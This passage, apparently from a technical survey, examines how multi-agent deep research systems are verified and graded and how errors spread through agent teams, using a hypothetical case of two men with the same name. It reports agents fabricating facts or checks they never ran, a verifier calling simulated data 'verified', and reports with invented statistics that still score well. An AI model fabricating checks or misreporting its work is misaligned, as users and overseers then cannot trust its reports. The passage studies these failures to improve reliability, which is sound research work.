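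The error labels are only moderately reliable. For 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. It was 0.71 between two annotators working separately, so people also found some sentences hard to classify. The method's supporting passages matched the annotators' for 75% of the relevant sentences.

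Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 3.8% and 70.8%, but they could explain differences of a few points. The judge's instructions also count a sentence as fully supported if most of its information is supported, so a sentence with one wrong date could pass. The method excludes tables, even though a report on road contracts might put most of its figures in one.

### Adding citations after the writing

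The citation agent in Anthropic's Research feature receives the documents and the finished report, and finds the places that need a citation, so it can restore citations that the writer left out. Omitting citations was the most common mistake AI-Q's coordinator made.

If this agent reads the original court file, it can see that Brandt's role was only an allegation, but from the subagent's note alone, it has the same gap in its knowledge as the writer. It also needs permission to reject a false sentence. Anthropic doesn't say what its agent does when no document supports a claim. An agent that has to cite something may choose the closest page, producing a link that works and is relevant but doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues often found such links. They cite a 2025 study by Saxena and colleagues that compared citing during writing with citing afterward and found a trade-off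 between covering more claims and citing them correctly.

*LawCompass* adds citations during the writing. It gives every statute, case, web page and uploaded document a numbered label in a catalogue, and instructs the agents to cite only those labels. Users can click on a label to read the original text. Restricting citations to the catalogue makes invented sources less likely, but an agent can still cite a real statute for a claim that the statute doesn't support.

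The evaluation of *LawCompass* didn't measure how often that happens. It tested whether the system retrieved relevant passages for 20 legal queries, and measured how much users trusted the evidence. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 among users with a legal background and 4.5 among those without one. Users with a legal background may have noticed problems that the others missed, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

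An ordinary program can check some things without a model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that existing tests of deep research systems don't verify whether cited web addresses exist. To check this, Hirsch and colleagues compared every address in a report with the run's log of retrieved pages and dropped any that weren't in it. The writer's mistaken beliefs can't bias such a check, but it only shows that the team retrieved the page.

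### Verifiers that share the writer's model

LEAD-RL, a system by Wu and colleagues, checks the work at two stages before releasing an answer. First, a local verifier checks a subagent's report against its brief and evidence. If the report fails, the subagent receives feedback and has to revise it or search further. A global verifier then checks the most important claims and the citations in the coordinator's answer, and whether the answer meets the conditions in the question. If it fails, the coordinator has to do more research.

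The local verifier can catch a subagent that claims more than its evidence shows, before the coordinator builds on the claim. The global verifier can catch an unmet condition that no subagent was responsible for, such as a date in the question that the answer doesn't fit.

Both verifiers run on the same model as the writer, with different instructions, and neither has the correct answer to compare against. By looking at the evidence afresh, they may catch a careless slip, such as a wrong digit, but they are less likely to catch an error that comes from the model itself. If the model tends to treat two men named Paul Brandt as one person, it may do so both when writing the report and when checking it.

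Suppose a draft contains ten errors and the verifier catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all ten, two remain on average. But if five come from a misunderstanding the verifier shares with the writer, it catches only four of the other five on average, and six remain. Running the same verifier again would hardly help with those five. Checking the draft with a different model, a person or a source the writer hasn't used would be more likely to find them.

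Wu and colleagues don't report results with and without the verifiers, so the verifiers' effect is unknown. The training results do show that the local verifier misses some harmful reports. Reports must pass it to reach the coordinator, yet after full training the judge that knew the correct answers still labelled almost a tenth of those that passed it as harmful. This is a demanding test for the verifier, because some reports look misleading only to a judge who knows the answer.

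### Confidence scores

A report can also show readers which claims have weaker support. In the system from *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, each claim in the report has a confidence score. Scores above 6 count as high and scores below 4 as low. The research model updates its score after most steps as it thinks, searches and reads.

The score comes from an extra part of the model that developers trained alongside the rest. It estimates how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion, not the probability that the conclusion is true, so a score of 8 doesn't mean the conclusion has an 80% chance of being right.

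The paper nevertheless tests the scores against correct answers, using expected calibration error (ECE). This measure sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 80% confidence and gets 30 of them (60%) right, then gives 50 answers with 40% confidence and gets 20 of them (40%) right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

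On a set of difficult search questions, the system had a normalised ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.53 for the worst of the seven models. Zero would be perfect, so even the best result is a large error. The test also used separate questions, so it provides little evidence about the scores readers see beside claims in a finished report.

In one example run, a model's confidence score rose without new evidence. The model searched for the investment principles of Duan Yongping, a Chinese investor, and one search result listed three: don't sell short, don't borrow money and don't touch what you don't understand. At that point, the model's confidence was 3. It rose to 8 after the model opened the result, even though the text it received contained only the sentence it had already seen in the search results.

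The score depends on the same reading of the evidence as the answer, so a misreading can affect both. In the road case, a model that had only the court-file snippet might report high confidence that Brandt holds the shares for someone else, because the claim is explicit in the snippet. A low score is still a useful warning, but the source needs to be opened even when the score is high.

### A supported claim can still be false

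Citation passes, verifiers and confidence scores mostly compare a claim with evidence the team has already collected, so a false claim can pass all three if that evidence is wrong. For example, a writer might cite the deed for sentence 6 in the ten-sentence report. The deed names a Paul Brandt as the owner of the house, so the sentence counts as supported. If the owner is a different Paul Brandt, sentence 6 is false, and so is the conclusion in sentence 10.

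A claim can also be true even if the source it cites doesn't support it. A researcher agent in AI-Q wrote that an investment by the accounting firm PwC amounted to 0.5% of its annual fees, and cited a press release that didn't give the figure, though other documents did. The percentage may well be right, but a reader couldn't have confirmed it from the link.

Researchers don't always distinguish between whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Onweller and colleagues call their strictest measure "factual accuracy", although it only records whether the cited page supports the claim. DRACO, a test based on 100 tasks from real use of the search product Perplexity, scores the two separately. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the best system reached 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.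 Although the averages are close, they don't show whether the same claims passed both tests.

The team has to look beyond the cited source to check whether a claim is true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes ReportBench, a test that compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones on the web. An investigating team could also search the web for evidence on its most important claims, including those that already have a citation. A newer register filing might show that Brandt sold the shares, and a date of birth might show that the deed belongs to someone else. These searches can turn up misleading pages, so the checking agent needs a source that doesn't just repeat the first.

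When no such source exists, the writer can make the sentence accurate by saying who made the claim. "Brandt holds the shares for another person" is false if the claimant was mistaken, but "In a lawsuit, the claimant alleged that Brandt held the shares for another person, and the court made no finding" is true either way, and the court file supports all of it.

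## How reports are graded

When researchers know the right answer to a question, they can grade an agent by comparing its answer with the known one. An investigative report, such as one on whether a road firm's owner has a tie to an official, has no answer key, so researchers grade it against criteria, usually with another language model as the grader. An agent team can do well on both kinds of test and still write a report whose main claim is wrong.

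### Tests with a known answer

A BrowseComp question has one short answer that is hard to find and easy to check, like the cricket puzzle whose answer was 34. According to Wu and colleagues, a model grader picks out the agent's final answer and checks whether it means the same as the correct one, allowing a small margin for numbers. Only the final answer is graded, so a lucky guess gets full marks and a good search that ends in a wrong answer gets none.

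Agents tested on BrowseComp search the live web, where pages change and search engines can return different results over time. BrowseComp-Plus takes questions from BrowseComp but limits every agent to the same fixed collection of documents. Developers can then change only the model or only the search tool and see how each affects the results. But the collection has to contain the evidence for each answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recognise that evidence is missing.

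Two other tests ask for lists. A DeepSearchQA question can have a set of correct answers, as in "Which companies has Paul Brandt directed?" Suppose there are ten, and the agent names eight, of which six are right. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and its F1 score is

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

WideSearch asks for a table of facts about many items and also uses F1 scores. These scores give every item the same weight, so leaving out the one company with the road contracts lowers the score no more than leaving out a dormant company.

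### Tests that mark a report

DeepResearch Bench has 100 specialist-written tasks across 22 fields, some in English and some in Chinese. One task is to find evidence for or against the idea that an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have measurable effects on its region. Each report gets two scores, RACE for its quality and FACT for its citations.

RACE covers comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. A model grader marks both the report and a reference report, using criteria adapted to the task. The score is the report's share of the combined marks:

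RACE = report's marks / (report's marks + reference report's marks)

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 0.5, or 50 on the 100-point scale that many papers use. This is why good systems tend to score in the low fifties.

FACT measures citation accuracy, the percentage of citations that support their claims, and effective citations, the average number of such citations per task. A report can have more effective citations than another but lower accuracy. For example, if 40 of a report's 80 citations support their claims, it has more effective citations than a report with 18 out of 20, but its accuracy is 50% rather than 90%.

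Deep Research Bench II grades reports on rubrics instead of general qualities. Each rubric is a single requirement that a report either meets or misses. The rubrics come from reports by human experts, and a report's score is the share of rubrics it meets. In the road case, one rubric might be "The report names the holding company that owns the firm."

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran several set-ups on this test. The set-ups met between 48.40% and 55.67% of the requirements. The best was their own system, SAIGE, which starts a subagent only when it predicts that a part of the work can be done independently.

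| Test | What the score measures | A strong result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Share of correct answers | 86.2%, Argus with 64 subagents |
| DeepSearchQA | F1 for a set of answers | 93.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the team set-up of Wu and colleagues |
| WideSearch | F1 for the entries in a table | 79.0%, Moonshot AI's agent swarm |
| DeepResearch Bench | RACE, on the 100-point scale | 53.6, Open Deep Research with GPT-5 |
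| Deep Research Bench II | Share of rubrics passed | 55.67%, SAIGE with GPT-5.6 Luna |

These results come from different set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They also leave out the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may do better.

### A high score for a wrong report

Suppose a team writes a polished report on the road case and concludes that Paul Brandt, who controls the firm, owns a house with the official's brother-in-law. The deed is genuine, but it belongs to Brandt's cousin, who has the same name. The records show no tie between the firm's owner and the official. The report might receive these marks:

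| Measure | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 9 out of 10 | It covers the firm, the contracts and the official's family |
| Insight | 9 out of 10 | It connects a deed with a court file |
| Instruction-following | 9 out of 10 | It answers both parts of the question |
| Readability | 9 out of 10 | It is clear and well organised |
| Citation accuracy | 19 of 20 citations | The deed does name a Paul Brandt |
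| Rubrics passed | 18 of 20 | It misses the two about the cousin and the lack of a tie |

If the four qualities count equally and the reference report earned 32 marks out of 40, the RACE score is 36 / (36 + 32) = 0.53, about as high as the score in the results table. The false link raises the score because it earns most of the mark for insight.

A less detailed report might find the cousin, state that the records show no tie, and leave out four points about the firm's history. It would pass only 16 of the 20 rubrics and rank below the report with the wrong answer. A rubric test could prevent this by failing any report that gets the central answer wrong.

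### How far model graders agree with experts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared eight model graders with human experts on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens, including research reports and medical reviews. Most of the tests measured how often a grader preferred the same one of two texts as the experts did. Agreement averaged 56.4% across all graders and settings, and the best combination reached 67.4%. Guessing would give roughly 50%, or less where the experts' scores tied, because the grader must then also call a tie to agree.

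Rubrics with clear criteria raised average agreement from 54.8% to 70.8% on 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench, but only from 41.8% to 47.9% on 640 reports that kept their original tables, figures and layout. Graders became less accurate as reports in the second set got longer, but their accuracy showed no steady decline with length on DeepResearch Bench.

Graders can also overrate a report because it is long and well structured. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question was how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. A report of about 12,000 tokens discussed the software at length but gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, compared with a human score of 5.87. The researchers picked this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often graders make this mistake.

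The order of the reports affects some graders' choices. When the researchers swapped the two texts in each pair of medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its first choice in 55.6% of pairs, and the most consistent grader did so in 21.1%. Grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduces this bias but doubles the number of gradings.

Two graders can also agree on a ranking but not on the scores. In *FinReasoning* (2026), a test of financial reports, two model graders' scores had a correlation of about 0.94, but one grader scored consistently higher than the other. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), agreement between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 depended on what they were grading. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.944 for accuracy on one kind of finance task, but −0.056 for citations on another kind. In the second case, one grader's ranking didn't help predict the other's. Scores from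 different graders therefore aren't comparable without a correction.

Developers can test a grader before they rely on it. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts rated 72 reports, and the researchers used these ratings to check their scoring method. The researchers also compared three model graders with 3,695 rubric judgments that people had reviewed, and chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with those judgments most closely.

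Experts are an imperfect standard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while the model grader agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. With only ten pairs, the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A grader that agrees with experts only two-thirds of the time may therefore be doing about as well as anyone could. *DeepFact* (2026) adds that agreement between experts can't reveal an error they all make.

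### Whether the grader opens the sources

A grader that reads only the report can't tell a true statement from an invented one with a plausible link. Chen and colleagues didn't test graders that look things up. Grading the four qualities in RACE doesn't require opening the cited pages either, whereas FACT depends on what those pages contain. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* argues that the four qualities don't reliably measure whether a report deserves trust.

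This helps to explain how TrajectoryKit's reports could score about as well as MS-Agent's on overall quality despite their invented statistics.

Even a grader that opened the deed would miss the mistake about Brandt. To catch it, the grader would need to search for a second person of that name, which is part of the investigation itself.

### Errors behind the scores

Developers can't tell from a low score what went wrong, and an agent can score well despite making mistakes. Yu and colleagues therefore based their error analysis on full traces. They drew up the error categories from a sample of traces they had read. A program then separated each tool call from the reasoning behind it, and GPT-5 labelled the errors.

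For deep search, they ran GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B on 403 questions from four tests. They counted technical errors, such as putting a web address into a search engine or opening a page that blocks automated access, mainly for MiroThinker-30B. It made such errors in 25% of its steps on BrowseComp and 72% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, yet it answered 17% of the BrowseComp questions correctly and 63% of the GAIA questions. Agents often recover from technical errors, so the number of errors is a poor guide to whether the final answer is correct.

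Mistakes in the search itself mattered more. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the two models made the following errors, sometimes more than one per question:

| Error in deep search | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective queries | 47 | 41 |
| Relying on snippets | 17 | 20 |
| Stopping too early | 4 | 20 |
| Ignoring evidence already found | 12 | 2 |
| Staying on an unproductive lead | 9 | 3 |
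| No error | 17 | 14 |

The shares vary greatly between tests. On XBench-DS, a Chinese search test, GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of 100 questions, while MiroThinker-30B did so on one.

Yu and colleagues point out that models with more error-free runs also gave more correct answers, and take this as support for their categories. But GPT-5 was given the correct answer when it labelled each search, and a run counted as successful only if the agent had found information matching that answer. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the labelling method. The exception to the pattern is GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS, which gave 41 correct answers but had only 19 error-free runs. At least 22 of its correct answers came from runs with a labelled error, so it may have guessed or relied on what it learned in training.

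For deep research, they ran Open Deep Research with GPT-5 and Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench:

| Number of reports with each error | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting from the question | 51 | 7 |
| Content that the sources don't support | 25 | 80 |
| Neglecting contradictions or over-relying on one source | 10 | 23 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |
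| RACE score | 0.536 | 0.480 |
| FACT score | 0.468 | 0.414 |

Step Deep Research included unsupported content in more than three times as many reports as the other system, but its RACE score was only about 10% lower. Someone choosing between the two by that score would learn little about their different weaknesses. Step Deep Research needs to leave gaps unfilled when it has no evidence, while the other system needs help keeping to the question.

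GPT-5 graded the reports and was also the model behind Open Deep Research. *FORCE-Bench* cites earlier research in which model graders often preferred text from their own model family, so part of the gap in error-free reports may come from the grader. The two systems also differ in design and model, and the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

### The same question asked twice

Most tests grade one report per question, but the next run on the same question may produce a very different one. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave one open-ended question about cybersecurity to Google's deep research system ten times. They listed the names in each report, such as organisations and products, and the web addresses it cited. For each pair of reports, they measured the overlap between the two sets, *A* and *B*:

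J(A, B) = items in both sets / items in either set

Identical sets have an overlap of 1, and sets with nothing in common have 0. The median overlap was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for web addresses. A typical report contained 162 names and 79 web addresses, so two typical reports would share about 35 names and one or two addresses. New names were still appearing at a steady rate in the tenth report.

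Reports can differ this much without contradicting each other, because an open question has many reasonable examples and different pages can support the same claim. The overlap was highest for countries and known attacker groups, which come from short lists, and near zero for security products. A narrow question about who owns a firm would probably give more consistent results. The study covers only one question and one system, but a reader of any single report on that question would have missed most of what the other nine found.

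Agents can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same simulated datasets repeatedly and decided whether financial returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. The agents didn't search the web, so different search results can't explain the disagreement.

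*Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) measures variation in answers, findings and citations separately. It measures variation in answers as the probability that two runs disagree. If seven of ten runs name Brandt as the owner and the other three all name the same other person, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 47%.

The researchers then made one part of the agent more random at a time: writing queries, summarising pages or drawing conclusions. Drawing conclusions contributed most to the variation, and randomness in early steps mattered more than in later ones because each step builds on those before it. Average variation fell by 22%, with no loss of quality, when the agent wrote its summaries and reasoning in a fixed structure and combined several versions of its early search queries.

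Variation between runs also makes small differences between systems hard to interpret. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent set-ups ten times each on programming tasks and found that gaps of around three percentage points often fall within this variation. On DeepResearch Bench, the Salesforce system led its best competitor by less than one point. In *TaxoBench* (2026), scores hardly changed over three runs when every agent received the same papers, but varied more when agents searched for their own. The best and worst systems stayed the same, so repeated runs may still support a broad ranking.

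A team working on the road case could run the investigation twice and compare the conclusions. If a tie appears in only one report, a person should check the evidence. Agreement between the reports is a less reliable signal, because the same model may confuse the two Paul Brandts both times.

### What the tests leave out

A grader that sees only the finished report can't tell which leads the team dropped. If the register mentions a second holding company and no subagent looks it up, the report loses no marks as long as the expert behind the rubrics missed it too. If the team does follow the lead and finds something the expert overlooked, the report gets no credit for it. A grader with access to the traces could list the people and companies that appeared in the documents but that the team never investigated.

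Tests of web search also need questions that an agent can answer from the web, so they show little about how a team behaves when the decisive record is on paper or only a former employee knows the facts. Graders may give a team no credit for disclosing that it couldn't open old court files, and a report that guesses at what the files contain may seem more complete to them.

Some questions have no agreed answer even when all the evidence is available. Experts might accept that the owner and the official are old friends but disagree about whether the official should have stayed out of the decision. Grading against a reference report treats one view as the correct answer. It would be fairer to grade whether a report presents the main positions and the evidence for each, but graders would still disagree about which positions it should include.

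Most tests also end when the team submits its report. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* that existing tests of deep research agents don't measure whether the agents can improve a report after feedback. An editor reading about Brandt's house would probably ask for his date of birth, and a test that grades only the first version can't show whether the team would then find its mistake.

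## How an error travels through the team

Mistakes can start in more places in a large team than in a single agent, so the reliability of the team's report depends heavily on how many errors the coordinator catches.

### The arithmetic of many subagents

Suppose a team has 20 subagents, each with a probability of 0.05 of making an error, and nobody checks their work. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.95^20 = 0.36, so the probability that at least one error reaches the report is 0.64. If the coordinator catches 80% of errors, the probability that a given subagent's error reaches the report is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the probability that at least one does falls to 1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18.

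Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the general formulas for *n* agents, an error probability of *p* and a coordinator that detects a share *d* of the errors:

- without checks: 1 − (1 − p)^n
- with checks: 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

If the coordinator catches 80% of errors, the average number of errors in the report falls fivefold, from 1 to 0.2. The probability of having any error falls only by a factor of about 3.5, because the team often makes several errors in the same report, and the coordinator has to catch all of them for the report to be error-free.

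The formulas assume that any single error spoils the report. In the road case, naming the wrong owner would ruin the report, but a wrong founding date for the firm would only be embarrassing. If only one error in five affects the conclusion, the probability of a spoiled report is 0.18 without checks and 0.04 with them. The formulas also assume that the coordinator makes no errors of its own, which is optimistic because most of the citation errors in AI-Q's reports began with its coordinator.

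Independence is probably the assumption that fails most often, because subagents usually run on the same model and may read the same pages. In the extreme case, either all 20 make the same error or none does. The probability of any error is then only 0.05, but when one occurs, all 20 reports contain it, so the coordinator can't find it by comparing them.

A coordinator that runs on the same model as its subagents may miss their errors, just as a verifier can miss those of a writer that shares its model. If the coordinator catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the probability that at least one reaches the report rises from 0.18 to 1 − 0.97^20 = 0.46.

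An error can do much more damage when it is in a source that agents share. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran six team layouts on three Qwen models, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and inserted false information into what the agents read. When only one agent received the false information, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When every agent that read the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

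A stronger model didn't prevent the damage. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without false information, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when a factual error reached all the agents. The size of the loss also depended on how the team was organized. A team of 14-billion-parameter models that exchanged messages freely fell from 38% to 8%, while a team of the same models that worked in rounds of feedback fell from 34% to 28%.

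### One mistaken identity, from note to conclusion

A mistake that starts with one subagent can become a shared one if the coordinator copies it into later briefs. In the road case, suppose the director of the holding company is a Paul Brandt whose date of birth is in 1974. His cousin, also called Paul Brandt, is 13 years older and owns a house with the official's brother-in-law. An investigation of 50 steps might then go as follows:

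| Step | What happens | What could have stopped the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A subagent reads the deed, which names "Paul Brandt, born 1961". It notes: "The brother-in-law owns the house with Paul Brandt, director of the holding company." | The deed doesn't mention the company, so the last five words have no source |
| 14 | The coordinator adds to its plan: "Tie found between the director and the official's family." | Comparing the note with the deed |
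| 15 | The coordinator briefs three subagents to find out more about "the partnership between the director and the brother-in-law". | A brief asking whether the two Brandts are the same man |
| 24 | One subagent finds a planning application for the house, signed by both owners, and reports it as a second source for the tie. | Noticing that the application confirms only who owns the house |
| 31 | Another subagent lists the director's date of birth from the register. | Comparing it with the date in the deed |
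| 44 | A verifier opens the deed, finds the name "Paul Brandt" and approves the claim. | Checking the man's identity as well as his name |
| 50 | The report concludes that the man who controls the road firm owns a house with the official's brother-in-law. | – |

By step 24 the team has two documents that seem to confirm the tie independently, but both are about the cousin. The subagents had no reason to doubt the tie, because the coordinator had stated it as a fact when it briefed them at step 15.

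The mistake is also harder to remove by then. At step 9, someone could have corrected it by deleting five words from a note. After step 15, the team would have to correct the plan, withdraw the briefs and recheck everything the subagents found while following them. If the coordinator only rewrote the doubtful sentence in the draft, the plan would still contain the false tie, and the next round of research could put it back in the draft.

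### What 95 failed runs contained

Real teams often fail in a similar way. In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six agent teams, mostly on questions with a known answer. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the final failure, then recorded how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and how the agents responded.

Faults usually entered early. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, the median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the wrong result appeared was two-thirds of the run.

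Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never performed. Misread or overlooked results made up 11%, and these took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for fabrications. The confusion of the two Brandts could belong to either of the last two groups, depending on whether the subagent misread the deed or invented the directorship.

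In CaptainAgent, a system whose manager assembles a group of specialist agents, 20% of the failures began when the task was handed over, before any research had started. In most of these cases, the manager gave the group a garbled or different question. The specialists could then work carefully and still answer the wrong question.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 41 of those, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 88% of the runs that contained such evidence, no agent acted on it.

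An agent, tool or verifier flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, and agents often responded by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or faulty plan behind the problem, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to the failed one. In the road case, after a fruitless search for the partnership, a coordinator might try another newspaper archive without asking whether the partnership exists.

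The finding that no response worked needs some caution, because Wang and colleagues chose only runs that had failed and recorded only faults that contributed to the failure. A team that corrected its mistake and gave the right answer would not be in the sample, so the study can't show how often teams recover. Even in these failed runs, agents repaired some errors.

### Controls that would have reached the faults

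For each run, Wang and colleagues also listed every control that could have detected the fault and acted on the part of the system it affected:

| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the fault |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents didn't use | 74% |
| A task contract, which fixes the goal and limits before work starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world again before acting | 43% |
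| A rule for stopping runs that have stalled | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

In the road case, an independent judge could have compared the two dates of birth at step 31. A rule against storing unsourced facts would have worked sooner, by blocking the words "director of the holding company" at step 9. Wang and colleagues chose this rule as the most direct control in 20 runs, more often than any other, mainly where an agent had made up facts.

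Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it. For example, restoring the coordinator to step 15 of the road case would bring back a plan that already contains the false tie.

These percentages are judgements about what could have happened, since nobody reran the teams with the controls in place. A judge that receives the right evidence may still overlook it, as many of the agents did.

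Wang and colleagues also used a language model for the annotation, giving each trace to a separate instance of Claude with written instructions. They report no measure of agreement with human annotators using the same instructions. In 88 runs, they could compare where Claude placed the start of the error with an earlier human label for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. Some difference is reasonable, because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude looked for the first harmful deviation. Claude placed the start later than the human label in 11 runs, usually because the agents had repaired the labelled error and another fault caused the failure.

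Both collections of traces appeared in 2025, so the agents in them are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes or notice them more often. The tasks were questions and programming problems in closed test environments, and none required a long report with citations.

Some failures came from the software around the agents. A text search of the larger collection found that 26 of the 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked the coordinator. In 25 of those runs, the software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Anyone looking only at that answer would have blamed the agents' reasoning.

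### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents in the study failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that rate would be more than 900%.

The paper itself invites the confusion. One passage defines error amplification as the team's probability of failure divided by the single agent's. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4, however, come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' traces, and the paper treats the ratio for whole tasks as a separate measure. Dividing the average failure rates in the paper gives a very different picture:

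| Layout | Error amplification in traces | Failure rate compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent team | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised team | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid team | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised team | 4.4 | 1.01 |

A centralised team therefore failed about as often as a single agent, and an independent team failed about 18% more often. Errors in a trace may not change the answer, because the agents may correct them or never use the affected work.

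Banu's formulas lead to the same conclusion. If each agent has an error probability of *p*, a team of *n* agents can be at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent. Kim and colleagues mostly used teams of three or four, so for those teams the ratio couldn't exceed 4. Banu therefore uses the published figures to support the ranking of independent and centralised teams, but doesn't put them into the formulas.

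Kim and colleagues also used one amplification value per layout for all six test sets, so the value of 17.2 is not specific to web research. In their statistical model of performance, error amplification had no significant effect once they included other features of the teams. The efficiency of coordination and the extra work it required explained the differences between layouts better.

The paper's breakdown by type of error is more useful to someone designing an investigating team. An agent makes a "context omission" when it leaves out a fact, such as a person or relationship, that the team has already established and now needs. The rate of context omissions was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones, while the rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% and 9.1% respectively. A coordinator that receives both the deed and the register entry has a chance to notice that the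 dates of birth differ.

More communication also creates new errors. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where subagents can also contact each other.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams with some form of cross-checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, compared with a single agent. This suggests that a catch rate of 80% may be too hopeful, although the reduction in errors is not quite the same as the share of errors that a coordinator catches. With a catch rate of 22.7%, the team of 20 subagents would have a 55% chance of at least one error in its report.

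### Predicting where an error will spread

Yu, Lu and colleagues built a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to help developers identify, before they put a team to work, which agents pass on errors. It measures how each agent reacts to an error, then combines the reactions according to which agents send messages to which.

The measurements come from pairs of runs on the same question, one normal and one containing a deliberate error. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the content changed at each agent's input and output. It scores factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task separately.

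REPA then estimates two sets of numbers for each agent:

- x_in = A · f, where *f* contains the changes in the messages and other material the agent receives, and *A* describes how they affect its input
- x_out = M · x_in, where *M* describes how much of the change in its input the agent passes on, and in what form

In an example with only factual errors, if a false statement changes a subagent's input by 0.8 and the subagent passes on half of that, its report changes by 0.4. If the coordinator's input changes by 60% of this amount and the coordinator passes on 90%, the final answer changes by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.22. If two such subagents receive the same false statement, REPA adds their contributions and predicts a change of 0.43. After the initial measurements, REPA needs only the size of the error at its source and the structure of the team to make this prediction.

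The researchers tested the predictions by comparing them with the measured effects of errors under different conditions. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean it ordered the conditions perfectly. A simpler method, which linked the original error directly to the final answer and left out the agents in between, reached 0.47.

REPA was much less accurate about the size of the effects. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. In a further test across ten subject areas, the rank correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93. A developer could use REPA to decide which part of a team to fix first, but not to estimate how badly an error would damage a report.

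Yu, Lu and colleagues also tested REPA as a repair tool. In each test, they disabled one agent's function and used REPA to identify that agent. It succeeded in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that looked only for large local changes. In a related test, disabling parts of the team lowered its accuracy from 32% to about 17%. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to about 31%.

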